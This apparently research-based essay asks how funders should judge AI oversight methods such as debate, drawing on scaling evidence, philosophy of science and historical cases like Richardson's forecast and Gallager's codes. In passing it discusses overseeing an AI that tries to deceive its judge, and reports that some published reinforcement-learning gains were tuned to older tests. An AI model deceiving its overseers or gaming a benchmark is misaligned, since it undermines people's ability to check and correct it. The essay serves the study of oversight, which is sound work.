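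Graded scores improve the odds of seeing progress early, but they don't make progress reliably predictable. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted a model's average error over many tasks from smaller training runs, but left individual tasks to future work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined individual tasks and found that most followed no predictable law. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. A funder is nearly always backing a single method, whose results are harder to predict than an average over many tasks.

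A funder should ask for a graded measure at several model sizes. In debate, that could be the probability the judge gives to the right answer, or the share of debates in which the honest side raises the decisive point. If that share rose from 20% to 35% to 50% as the debaters got stronger, the funder would have a good case for continuing even if the judge's accuracy stayed flat. If the share stayed flat too, the claim that the method will work with better models would need other support. The work on self-critique suggests also measuring how much harder mistakes become to catch as models get stronger, because that difficulty can grow faster than the oversight method improves.

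### Failures that nobody writes up

This evidence doesn't give a reliable success rate for methods, because researchers rarely publish ideas that failed on both small and large models. Wei and colleagues' table of techniques that need scale has 13 entries, all successes, because a technique had to start working to be included. The BIG-Bench count is better because it includes the tasks that every model failed. The inverse-scaling contest has the opposite bias, because it paid people to find cases where larger models do worse.

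The distortion could be large, though nobody has the real numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 methods fail on small models and 20 of them later work. If researchers publish 18 of the 20 successes and only 10 of the 80 failures, a funder who reads all 28 papers will see a success rate of 64%, when the true rate is 20%.

Published gains can also be overstated. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5B model. One team had reported gains of 10–15% on maths tests, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Two other models did somewhat better on the 2024 AIME, but their gains mostly vanished on the 2025 problems, which suggests that the teams had tuned their methods to the older test. Only one model, DeepScaleR, was clearly better across the board.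 Reinforcement learning therefore worked in one case at a size far below the 7B at which DeepSeek had given up, although the 1.5B model had first learned from DeepSeek's largest model.

DeepSeek described methods that failed in its own work, including process reward models and a search method borrowed from game-playing AI, and added that they might still work for others. Most research groups have little reason to report their failures. A funder can give them a reason by agreeing with a grantee in advance on which model sizes to test and which score will be used to judge the method, and by paying for the write-up whatever the result.

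## How historians and philosophers judge ideas that come too early

Supporters of a method that fails today often say it is ahead of its time. In 1972 the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent tried to give that phrase a meaning beyond "ignored at first and right in the end". In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, he called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. This definition could help funders because they can apply it while an idea is still in doubt.

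### Avery and Mendel

Stent's main example was the discovery that genes consist of DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues extracted DNA from virulent pneumonia bacteria and used it to make a harmless strain virulent. Geneticists discussed the result widely but did little with it for eight years. Many scientists still believed that DNA repeated the same four chemical units in the same order in every organism, and a molecule that never varies cannot carry information. At a 1950 meeting celebrating fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave Avery's discovery more than a passing mention, and that one doubted that the active substance was pure DNA.

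Two findings supplied the missing steps. Erwin Chargaff showed that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between organisms, so DNA might vary after all. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase showed that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of the viral DNA enters and at least 80% of the protein stays outside. Within a few months scientists were speculating about a genetic code.

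Biologists took much longer to accept Gregor Mendel's work. In 1865 he concluded from breeding peas that heredity works through separate units. Nobody could say where in the body such units might be, and biologists were not used to statistical arguments. By 1900 they had seen chromosomes divide and had started using statistics, so Mendel's results made sense to them.

Stent thought scientists were often right not to pursue premature claims. In the 1960s some psychologists reported that an untrained animal could acquire memories from a trained one if injected with its tissue. Few neurophysiologists tried to check this, although a true result would have been very important. The experiments were hard to repeat, and nothing known about the brain suggested how molecules in the tissue could store a memory. Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solids was ridiculed and not rediscovered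 until the 1950s, yet even he agreed that science needs a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts the accepted view.

In *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a 2002 volume edited by Ernest Hook, scientists, historians and philosophers replied to Stent. According to the volume, Stent feared that scientists would be overwhelmed by false leads if they took every premature claim seriously. The volume grew out of the question of why scientists reject some discoveries that later prove valid. That question excludes ignored claims that were wrong, so even with good answers to it, a funder couldn't tell how often neglected ideas succeed.

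The delays also have rival explanations. One microbiologist attributed the neglect of Avery's work to his quiet and modest personality, and others have pointed out that Mendel was a monk in a remote monastery. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, add obscure journals, religious and political doctrine, and barriers between disciplines. Better publicity might overcome some of these obstacles, but even with it, nobody in 1944 would have known how DNA could carry information.

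Zuckerman and Lederberg also provide evidence against Stent's account of Avery. Joshua Lederberg heard about Avery's result as a student at Columbia, read the paper promptly, and became more interested in whether bacteria exchange genes. In 1946 he and Edward Tatum showed that they do. So at least one researcher built on Avery's work six years before Hershey and Chase. Stent could reply that Lederberg used only part of Avery's result, since his experiment with Tatum did not depend on what genes are made of. Even so, prematurity looks like a matter of degree, because a discovery can be useful for some purposes and not others.

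### Discoveries that could have come sooner

Lederberg and the sociologist Zuckerman called the discovery of gene exchange in bacteria "postmature", meaning that scientists could have made it much earlier. To qualify, a discovery must have been possible with the methods of the earlier time, and scientists then must have been able to understand it and see why it mattered. Judging this takes hindsight and some guesswork. Linus Pauling, for example, found the alpha helix, a common shape in proteins, in a few hours. He saw no reason why he could not have found it 11 years earlier, but he had been busy with other problems.

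Bacteriologists had a different reason for the delay. In the 1870s Ferdinand Cohn classified bacteria as "fission fungi", which reproduce only by splitting. His successors came to blame any sign of variation on contaminated samples, and they avoided experiments on it, which they considered error-prone and slightly disreputable. Zuckerman and Lederberg think the discovery was technically possible by 1908, when a researcher named Browning used drug resistance to pick out particular bacteria, but nobody made it for another 38 years.

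The experiment was also a gamble. With the techniques of 1946, gene exchange could be seen in only about 5% of strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, so someone choosing strains at random would have needed to try 45 for a 90% chance of success. A negative result would not have proved that bacteria never exchange genes. Lederberg could take the risk because he was a medical student who did not need a thesis, and Tatum could because his laboratory had several other projects. Zuckerman and Lederberg conclude that risky problems fall mainly to people who are well established or have little to lose.

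Lederberg arrived in Tatum's laboratory in March 1946 and had the result by early May. The speed of that test matters for Stent's advice to ignore unconnected claims. Suppose one neglected idea in a hundred is right. If each takes two months to check, a discovery takes about 17 years of one researcher's time, which could be worthwhile. If each takes five years, a discovery takes 500. A funder should care about how long the first test takes as much as how plausible the idea sounds.

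Some of the research on debate may have been postmature, meaning it could have been done earlier. Barnes and Christiano didn't need a language model to find obfuscated arguments in 2020, so people could have found them in 2018. The prover-estimator rules of 2025 didn't require one either, though theorists may have needed the intervening years to think of them. Work like this is a good place for a funder to start because all it needs is people to do it.

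### A missing link or a missing tool

Mendel's contemporaries did not know what to do with separate units of heredity. When Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate the weather by hand, other scientists could follow his method, but it needed a computer. Both ideas came too early, but Stent's definition covers only Mendel's.

This difference matters to a funder. If nobody can connect an idea to accepted knowledge, nobody can tell which discovery would make it usable or estimate when it will come. If the idea only lacks a tool, researchers can describe the tool, estimate how good it has to be, and work on the rest of the method in the meantime.

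Debate has lacked a tool, namely models that can argue well, and perhaps also judges who can follow the arguments. In 2018 Irving and colleagues tied debate to known results about games and computation, and within two years other researchers understood it well enough to find serious faults. A logical step is also missing, because nobody has shown that ordinary training leads to the honest strategies described in the proofs. But researchers can run experiments on that step now, whereas nobody in 1865 could have set out to find Mendel's units on a chromosome.

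Stent's case for ignoring premature claims therefore doesn't justify ignoring debate. But the eventual acceptance of Avery's and Mendel's ideas also gives supporters of debate little reason for confidence. Those ideas were already right when they were published and needed other people to catch up, whereas a method that lacks a tool may turn out not to work when the tool arrives.

### Pursuing an idea without accepting it

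Philosophers of science call an idea "pursuit-worthy" if it deserves further work. In the 1970s Larry Laudan separated this question from whether scientists should accept the idea. As Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rationally warranted promise*, accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, which requires evidence. Pursuing it means working out its details, applying it to new cases and testing it, none of which requires believing it.

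Laudan had a historical reason for the distinction. According to *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on pursuit-worthiness, he noted that every new research tradition starts out less acceptable than its rivals. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new tradition could get going. He also observed that a scientist can work in two traditions at once.

The distinction fits debate well. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety argument from debate today, but they can consistently still want people to work on it. Likewise, ten years of grants would show that funders found debate worth pursuing, but a company could not cite them as evidence that its debate-trained model was safe.

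According to *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990), Laudan proposed that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals. The rate depends on how well the tradition's theories solve problems over time. Suppose one tradition has solved 100 problems and solves one more each year, while a newer one has solved ten and solves five more each year. A scientist could reasonably accept the older tradition's theories while working on the newer one.

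Von Eckardt criticised this rule, focusing on whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. The rule is hard to apply to a method that depends on capable models, because the method may solve no practical problems until models reach a capability threshold. Its rate of progress would then be zero whether the threshold is one year away or thirty. In 2022, debate would have looked hopeless if only experiments counted, and fairly healthy if solved theoretical problems counted too. The rate can also make debate look too promising, since better models may not be the reason for the improvement between 2024 and 2026.

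### Lakatos's test and the missing deadline

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, also judged ideas by how they developed over time. He assessed "research programmes", each a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims. When a prediction fails, scientists change the auxiliary assumptions around the core. According to *Imre Lakatos* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a programme is progressive if each new version predicts something new and surprising, and some of these predictions come true. Newton's programme was progressive when Halley used it to predict the return of a comet. A programme is degenerating if it predicts nothing new or its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos accused Marxists of this because they explained each failed prediction after the event.

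Under this test a programme can abandon every version of its theory and still make progress. That suits debate, whose researchers have replaced its rules several times. Its hard core is roughly that an opponent helps a weak judge find the truth, and its auxiliary assumptions concern the rules, the debaters and the questions. A researcher who blames every null result on weak models is predicting that better debaters will help under the same rules. Arnesen and colleagues confirmed this prediction for reading questions in 2024, which counts in debate's favour, even though blaming the models can look like the kind of excuse Lakatos disliked.

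The newer results are harder to classify because several come from critics who were free to agree with the proposer, which weakens their role as opponents. Lakatos had a related worry about researchers who end up solving only problems of their own making. He complained that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had set out to explain how facts support scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. A funder could similarly ask whether debate research that improves the marking of programming exercises, though useful, also helps people oversee a system that is trying to deceive its judge.

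Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, thought the test had no force. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so without a time limit, scientists would never know when to apply Lakatos's standards. But any limit looks arbitrary. "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Feyerabend asked in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970). A limit would also condemn programmes that might have recovered.

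Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists or grant-giving agencies on what to do about them. In his view, people could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its failures. Feyerabend thought this hardly differed from letting everyone do as they liked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend contain jokes and threats but no counter-argument, and the problem is still open.

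An episode from Lakatos's own circle shows the danger of judging a research programme too soon. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of massive differences in scores between generations. Heredity could not explain these differences, because the higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones. A funder who had acted on Urbach's verdict would have abandoned the environmental programme before Flynn's evidence put it ahead.

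Lakatos's reply doesn't much help a funder, who has to make a decision. But Feyerabend's objection is also less damaging to a funder than to a philosopher looking for rules that hold for all of science, because ending a grant does not declare an idea dead, and someone else can take it up. The limit can also be a level of capability instead of a date. For example, a research group could agree to stop if debaters who reach a stated level of skill still do not help the judge. Its members would then find it hard to ask for more time, since they themselves said how much skill would be enough. They could still claim that they had set the level too low, and a funder might accept that claim the first time.

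### Later criteria and a general doubt

Other philosophers have looked for signs of promise that do not require a track record, and *What Should We Do in Science?* lists several of them. For Laurie Anne Whitt, an idea must be empirically fertile and conceptually viable, meaning roughly that it leads to new research and its concepts are coherent. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer look for a programme for further work and for the potential to explain things, support many inferences and become consistent. They want alternatives in reserve because even the best theories may collapse. The same argument applies to oversight, where today's leading method might fail on the next generation of models.

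These criteria are easier to meet than to fail. Debate has a programme for further work and leads to plenty of new research, but the same is true of many methods that will never work. The criteria also rely on "potential" consistency or explanatory power, which is exactly what a sceptic and a supporter would disagree about.

Duerr and Fischer take a more economic approach, following the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce. They weigh what scientists expect to learn from an idea against the resources needed to pursue it. This favours research that will be informative whatever the result. Physicists argued this way for looking for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, since either finding it or ruling it out would teach them a lot. A debate experiment that changes only the debaters is informative in the same way, because a funder also learns something useful from a null result.

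Jamie Shaw doubts that any general criterion for judging an idea's promise can work. Shaw takes the argument from Feyerabend. As *What Should We Do in Science?* recounts it, people have to judge promise by what they currently know, and the research itself may overturn that knowledge. Galileo's work clashed with much of what his contemporaries accepted, so by their standards they should have dropped it. If this is right, we can recognise a promising idea only in retrospect. But Shaw allows that people can predict the course of research fairly well in some contexts.

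*What Should We Do in Science?* answers that a funder doesn't need to predict the result. Nobody knows whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but people can judge whether an expensive fusion experiment is good enough to help settle the question. This seems right. Shaw's argument is also weaker against debate than against a new astronomical theory, because debate aims to help a judge reach the right answer, and it is hard to imagine a discovery that would make this the wrong aim. The measures of success are less secure, as the problems with using consultancy as a comparison show, and a funder should expect to revise them during a long programme.

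### Five questions for a funder

None of these writers offers a procedure for choosing grants. The following questions combine their arguments, and nobody has tested whether funders who ask them choose better grants.

1. Have the researchers named the missing ingredient?
2. Can anyone measure how far away it is?
3. Do partial results improve as the ingredient improves?
4. Are there predictions to check on the way?
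5. What result would end the programme?

Stent's work supports asking researchers what their method still lacks. Avery's paper stated that if DNA carried biological specificity, the chemical basis for it was still undetermined. Readers therefore knew what was missing, and Chargaff and others later supplied it. The psychologists who reported transfers of memory could not say specifically what was missing. A good answer from a debate researcher would be "critics that are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones", because "stronger models" would be too vague.

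Fischer (2025) argues in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that scientists should consider an experiment's feasibility and chance of success, as well as what they would learn from it. Estimates of feasibility and success are guesses without some measure of how far current models are from the capability a method needs. For debaters, the measure could be how often the honest side raises the decisive point. Even human debaters sometimes missed it, so models could do better than people. A researcher who is counting on better human judges should explain where those judges will come from.

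The question about partial results is based on Laudan's rate of progress. But progress per year is of little use to a funder if the missing ingredient arrives unevenly, so it is better to plot results against the ingredient itself, such as the judge's accuracy against the debaters' skill. Similarly, Penn and Bauer (2025) hold in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing* that a project is worth pursuing if it responds to experiments and model building. They compare Ptolemy's astronomy with the pseudoscientific belief that the sun goes round the earth. Debate's record here is mixed, since Arnesen and colleagues' results contrast with those of Engels and colleagues.

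Lakatos is the main source for asking what predictions an idea leads to. Fleisher (2022) adds in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* that being testable and suggesting new experiments are reasons to pursue a theory, even if they are not evidence that it is true. Debate does well here because its supporters can make testable predictions, such as that most arguments about real research questions are stable. The prediction should be one that could easily have failed, so a study to confirm that "debate will sometimes help" is not worth funding.

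The question about stopping comes from Karl Popper. Lakatos summarised Popper's view in 1968 as the claim that intellectual honesty means stating precisely the conditions under which you would give up your position. Feyerabend's objection is why a funder should get these conditions before the work starts, when nobody yet knows which ones would keep the project funded. For debate, one condition might be that the honest side raises the decisive point in nine out of ten debates on questions the judge cannot easily check, and the judge still does no better than when shown the answer alone. That result would rule out weak arguing as the excuse. The researchers could still propose looking for a better judge, so they would have to say beforehand whether that counts as the same programme.

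Funders using these questions would have made some bad decisions in the past. In 1865 they would have rejected Mendel on the first question, since nobody could have named chromosomes as the missing ingredient. The environmental explanation of IQ might have failed the fourth in 1974. The questions work best for ideas that lack a tool, and a funder who also hopes to find work like Mendel's would need a separate budget for ideas that fail them. That budget could go to many quick tests, like Lederberg's two months in Tatum's laboratory, by people who can risk finding nothing.

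## Scientific methods that waited for missing tools

Richardson had no computer when he tried to calculate the weather, but a computer running his calculation would have produced the same absurd forecast. He had a second problem, which he did not fully understand. Anyone who blames a method's failure on weak tools could be overlooking a similar problem.

### Richardson's forecast

Before computers, forecasters looked through old weather maps for one that resembled the current map and assumed that similar weather would follow. Richardson wanted to use the laws of physics instead. He divided the air over central Europe into columns about 200 km across and five layers deep, and calculated how fast the pressure and wind were changing. He did the arithmetic with a slide rule while driving ambulances in France during the First World War. He used observations from the morning of 20 May 1910, so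 he could compare his forecast with what had happened.

Richardson's result, published in 1922, was that the surface pressure at a point in Bavaria would rise by 145 hPa in six hours. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,000 hPa, so such a rise was impossible. The actual pressure had stayed nearly steady.

The meteorologist Peter Lynch explains the mistake in a chapter named after Richardson's book, *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*. If someone measured the sea while a passing wave was lifting it by one metre per second, and assumed it would keep rising at that rate until high tide six hours later, they would forecast a tide of more than 21 km. The atmosphere has similar fast ripples, called gravity waves, that hardly affect the next day's weather. Richardson's starting winds and pressures were inconsistent with each other, which put large ripples into his calculation, and he then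 multiplied a momentary rate of change by six hours.

A small mismatch is enough to do this. If air enters one side of a box faster than it leaves the other, the pressure $p$ in the box rises at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{p\,\Delta u}{L}$$

where $\Delta u$ is the difference in wind speed and $L$ is the width of the box. With a pressure of 1,000 hPa and a box 200 km wide, a difference of 1.3 metres per second, about walking pace, adds 140 hPa in six hours. Max Margules had warned of this problem in 1904. According to Lynch (2004), in *Richardson’s Forecast*, Margules showed that nobody could measure winds precisely enough to predict pressure this way, and concluded that forecasting was immoral.

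Lynch later repeated the forecast on a computer. His first challenge, according to American Scientist (2007), was to reproduce Richardson's wrong answer. Richardson had calculated a pressure change of 145.1 hPa, and the computer gave 145.4 hPa, according to Lynch's *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*. Lynch then adjusted the starting winds and pressures slightly to bring them into balance, which removed the ripples. With the same equations, the forecast change became −0.9 hPa.

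A much faster computer could have got round the problem by taking a great many short steps. It would have followed each ripple up and down, giving a forecast that was noisy but reasonable on average. Doing Richardson's own sums faster would still have produced 145 hPa, so someone would have had to know that short steps were necessary, and mathematicians did not publish the rule for choosing them until 1928.

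### A test that nobody ran

The method obviously needed more computing. Richardson estimated that 64,000 people with slide rules could keep pace with the world's weather, and Lynch puts the number nearer a million. The cause of the error in Richardson's forecast was harder to see. Richardson blamed errors in the wind measurements and suggested several ways to smooth the data. F. J. W. Whipple of the British Meteorological Office, who reviewed the work, came close to the real cause when he suggested that fast-moving waves had contributed to the error.

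Another reviewer, Napier Shaw, questioned Richardson's dismissal of the "geostrophic" wind, which forecasters calculate from the pressure map instead of measuring. Winds calculated this way roughly fit the pressures. In 1951 Karl-Heinz Hinkelmann proposed starting computer forecasts from these winds to limit the ripples.

In the 1920s, someone could have repeated Richardson's forecast by hand with geostrophic winds, and would probably have found a much smaller pressure change. Richardson estimated that a practised person needed about 96 hours to work out two columns. He sold blank calculation forms for two shillings a set, though it isn't known whether anyone ever used them. For less than three weeks' wages, a funder could have learned that his absurd result did not come from a lack of computing power.

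Almost nobody paid for further work on Richardson's method. The Met Office had employed him and let him work on it, but he was a pacifist and resigned in 1920 when the Office came under the Air Ministry. Cambridge University Press printed 750 copies of his book and still had some to sell in 1955.

### The ENIAC forecasts

Lynch lists four things that forecasters lacked in 1922: computing power, regular observations of the upper air, stable methods of calculation, and an understanding of how winds and pressures balance. Other people supplied most of these for their own reasons. Engineers built ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to calculate the paths of shells for the US Army. Wartime training increased the number of American meteorologists from 400 to 6,000, many of them skilled in mathematics.

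In 1946 the US Navy agreed to fund a weather project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, organised by the mathematician John von Neumann. Its members knew about Richardson's failure and looked for a way to avoid it. Jule Charney, who led the work, found simpler equations without gravity waves. This removed the source of the error and allowed longer time steps, which reduced the computation needed. For the ENIAC computer, the group simplified them further by treating the atmosphere as a single layer.

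In March 1950 five meteorologists began running the calculation, and they worked on it for 33 days and nights. They produced four 24-hour forecasts, each of which took about 24 hours to compute. Two years later a new machine in Princeton could compute such a forecast in five minutes.

The ENIAC weather forecasts were only partly successful. Lynch (2008) recreated them in *The ENIAC Forecasts* and scored them against later reconstructions of the weather. Their typical errors were mostly no smaller than those from assuming that the weather would not change, but three of the four forecasts were clearly better than that assumption at capturing differences in pressure from place to place. A funder who looked only at the size of the errors might have stopped the project just as it began to work.

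American forecasters started using the method daily in 1955. Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, reports that early results were disappointing, but accuracy began to improve by 1958 and the computer was starting to beat human forecasters by 1960. Yang thinks the early start helped because it made people work on practical obstacles such as getting data into the machine.

American forecasters were lucky that their single-layer model of the atmosphere suited the weather of the eastern United States better than the Atlantic weather that reaches Britain. The Met Office preferred a more complicated model, had less computing power to run it, and did not issue regular computer forecasts until 1965. A funder comparing the two countries in 1958 could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about computer forecasting.

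Having several possible sponsors helped the method. Sweden's weather institute thought such experimental work belonged in universities, so the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby went to the air force, which was already dissatisfied with ordinary forecasts. By September 1954, the Swedes were making real-time computer forecasts for military exercises, ahead of the Americans. Yang found that the biggest sponsor of the researchers in Japan was a newspaper.

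Much of Richardson's work turned out to be useful. Modern forecasts use something close to his full equations, with balanced starting data, and one of his smoothing methods resembles the filter that Lynch used to correct the 1910 forecast. According to ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022), five-day forecasts are now as good as one-day forecasts were in 1982. Richardson had also printed every step of his failed calculation, so Lynch could find out what went wrong.

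### Codes that were too costly to decode

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that people can send messages almost without error over a noisy channel, such as a bad phone line, up to a certain rate, now called the Shannon limit. His proof showed that codes close to this limit exist, but not how to find practical ones. Robert Gallager proposed a promising kind, low-density parity-check codes, in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT.

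Low-density parity-check codes add check bits to a message so that specific groups of bits each contain an even number of ones. If noise flips one bit, every group containing it has an odd number of ones. "Low-density" means that each group is small and each bit belongs to only a few groups. *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Gallager, 1962) gives a 20-bit example in which each bit belongs to three groups of four.

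Suppose each bit has a 10% chance of arriving wrong. A group adds up if an even number of its four bits are wrong. For any one bit, the chance that an even number of the other three are wrong is

$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2\times 0.1)^3}{2} = 0.756$$

So a group adds up 75.6% of the time if the bit is right and 24.4% if it is wrong. If all three of its groups add up, the chance that the bit is right rises from 90% to 99.6%. If none does, the chance falls to 23% and the decoder should flip the bit. The decoder does this for every bit, then repeats the process with the new probabilities, so reliable bits help correct doubtful ones.

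Gallager showed that the work per bit in each round does not grow with the length of the message, so engineers could estimate how much computation a decoder would need. It was too much for the electronics of the 1960s. Gallager was unsure how good the codes were, and later described to MIT News "a little bit of an inkling" but also a suspicion that they might not be good.

The 1962 paper acknowledges support from the US Army, Navy and Air Force, MIT's computing centre and a company called Melpar. Gallager (1963), a book on the same codes, also lists two civilian science agencies. Several of these sponsors supported the MIT laboratory as a whole, so they did not have to decide whether these codes would ever be practical.

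For the next thirty years hardly anyone worked on the codes. *Channel Coding*, a history by Costello and Forney, describes this neglect as understandable in the 1960s and 1970s but harder to explain after that, when it continued until the mid-1990s. Chips had improved enormously by then. In 1981 Michael Tanner pointed out that decoders of this type would suit integrated circuits, but researchers largely forgot his paper too.

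One reason may be that people had left the field. David Forney, a student at MIT in the early 1960s, told Pelkey (2016), in *Interview of G. David "Dave" Forney, Jr*, that people there thought information theory was more or less finished and were looking for other things to do. Forney was interested in the subject but spent most of a year avoiding it while choosing a doctoral topic. When cheap chips arrived, few people were left who might have thought to try Gallager's codes on them.

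The revival came from outsiders. In 1993 Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, who worked in electronics, presented "turbo codes", which, like Gallager's codes, are decoded by repeatedly updating probabilities. An MIT professor recalled that people "almost laughed them out of the room", but other researchers soon confirmed the results. Physicists and computer scientists then rediscovered Gallager's codes. *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes* (MacKay and Neal, 1996) found that these codes came almost as close to the Shannon limit as turbo codes.

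The original turbo code needed about 12% more signal power than the theoretical minimum for codes of its kind, while a later parity-check code with blocks of ten million bits needed only about 1% more. The main change to Gallager's design was to let some bits belong to more groups than others. National Academies Press describes parity-check codes as the most widely used error-correcting codes, found in mobile phones, among other things.

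A funder could have shortened the wait by paying someone to repeat Gallager's experiments every five or ten years on the latest computers. The same approach would suit debate. For instance, Michael and colleagues' comparison of human debaters with GPT-4 could become a standard test, repeated with each new generation of models.

### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many connections, were dormant for longer, though less completely. Frank Rosenblatt developed an early version in the late 1950s with US Navy money. It had only one layer of adjustable connections, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks cannot do some simple tasks. They also suspected, but did not prove, that adding layers would not help much.

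In 1969 neural networks lacked both fast computers and an established way to train several layers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised a training method, called backpropagation, in 1986. By 1990 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had a network that read handwritten postcode digits with a 1% error rate if it could reject the hardest 9%. But neural networks still did poorly on ordinary photographs, and in the following years many researchers turned to methods that were easier to analyse.

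Companies such as Bell Labs paid for some of the work in between, and from 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small group around Geoffrey Hinton. Meanwhile, chip makers were improving graphics chips for video games. These chips do many simple calculations at once, which is what a neural network needs. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li's group released ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs.

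In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, using two gaming chips for about six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker writes that an idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. She argues that most of the ingredients of modern neural networks, her main example, had existed for decades, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them. In 2012 a team at Google used 1,000 machines with ordinary processors for three days to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, Coates and colleagues trained one of that size in a couple of days on three machines with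 graphics chips.

Cireşan and colleagues provided good evidence for this view in 2010. They trained plain networks with ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card, using many distorted copies of the training images, and reached a record error rate of 0.35% on handwritten digits. But the 2012 network also used newer techniques. One of them made training about six times faster in a small test, which is roughly the gain from four years of hardware progress if computing speed doubles every 18 months. So hardware and data explain much, but not all, of the delay.

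Hooker's argument should make funders slower to dismiss a failed method, but supporters of any failed method can use it. Neural networks had a better case than most because they already worked on small problems. In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues also predicted that their results would improve with faster chips and larger datasets. Others could test this prediction, and it was correct.

### The quantum threshold

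Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so fragile that many physicists in the early 1990s doubted anyone could correct their errors. Checking a qubit by measuring it usually destroys the information in it. In 1995 Peter Shor showed how to avoid this by spreading one qubit's information over nine and measuring only whether they agree. Within a few years several groups had proved a threshold theorem, under which adding more qubits makes the stored information more reliable if each operation's error rate is below a certain level, and less reliable if it is above that level.

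In the surface code, the arrangement of qubits that many laboratories now use, the error rate of the protected qubit is roughly

$$\varepsilon_d \approx A\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{th}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

where $p$ is the error rate of the physical qubits, $p_{\text{th}}$ the threshold and $A$ a constant. The distance $d$ is the number of physical errors needed to corrupt the information without anyone noticing. If $p$ is half the threshold, raising $d$ by two halves the error. If $p$ is twice the threshold, the same step doubles it.

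Physicists therefore knew what was missing and could measure how far away it was. They could also bring the goal closer without better hardware, by designing codes that tolerate more errors. Early estimates put the threshold between one error in a million operations and one in ten thousand, but the surface code tolerates almost one in a hundred. US military and intelligence agencies paid for much of the early research, partly because a large quantum computer could break common forms of encryption. Companies such as Google and IBM joined later.

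Google Quantum AI came close to the threshold in 2023, when enlarging the code reduced the error per cycle only from 3.03% to 2.91%. The group's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reported a clear crossing. Each increase of two in distance cut the error by a factor of 2.14, and the largest code, with 101 qubits, had an error of 0.143% per cycle. If that rate continues, reaching one error in a million cycles would take ten more such increases and 1,457 qubits for each protected qubit. It may not continue, because tests of a simpler code also found rare bursts of errors, about one an hour, that affected many qubits at once.

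Other teams have since crossed the threshold. In 2025 a team led by Harvard physicists reported a similar factor using up to 448 atoms as qubits, and a Chinese team reported a factor of 1.4 on a superconducting chip. The amount of hardware thought necessary also fell again. Craig Gidney estimated in 2025 that factoring a 2,048-bit number, the size used in common encryption, would take fewer than a million physical qubits, down from 20 million in a 2019 estimate.

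Debate researchers have no comparable figure for the threshold they expect.

### Cyc

Cyc is a warning about methods that depend on something not yet available. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 at a research consortium of American companies in Texas. His earlier programs had discovered simple mathematical ideas and then run out of new ones, and he concluded that they had too little knowledge of the world to keep learning. The plan was for people to write down common knowledge as logical rules, such as that a person who dies stays dead, until Cyc had enough rules to understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading.

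In 1986 Lenat thought Cyc might need about 250,000 rules, and for some years he expected reading to replace hand-coding in the mid-1990s, but it did not. He kept working on Cyc until his death in 2023, and the company that took over the project was funded by government contracts and commercial customers. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), puts the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is 120 statements for every rule in Lenat's 1986 estimate, although statements and rules are not quite the same thing.

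Cyc produced software that customers paid for. In 2023 Lenat and Gary Marcus argued that Cyc's explicit reasoning could make language models more trustworthy, so a revival is possible. But the main prediction, that enough hand-written knowledge would let the program learn by itself, did not come true in four decades. Meanwhile, language models learned much of the same everyday knowledge from text, without Cyc's rules.

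### The five cases side by side

| Case | What was missing | Could people tell at the time? | Who paid during the wait | Early work that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson's forecast | Computing, upper-air data, stable calculation, balanced starting data | Computing, yes; balance, only partly | Almost nobody after 1920 | The equations, smoothing methods and a fully published failure |
| Parity-check codes | Cheap decoding | Yes, but few were watching when it arrived | Military and general research funds at first, then almost nobody | The codes and the decoder, with small changes |
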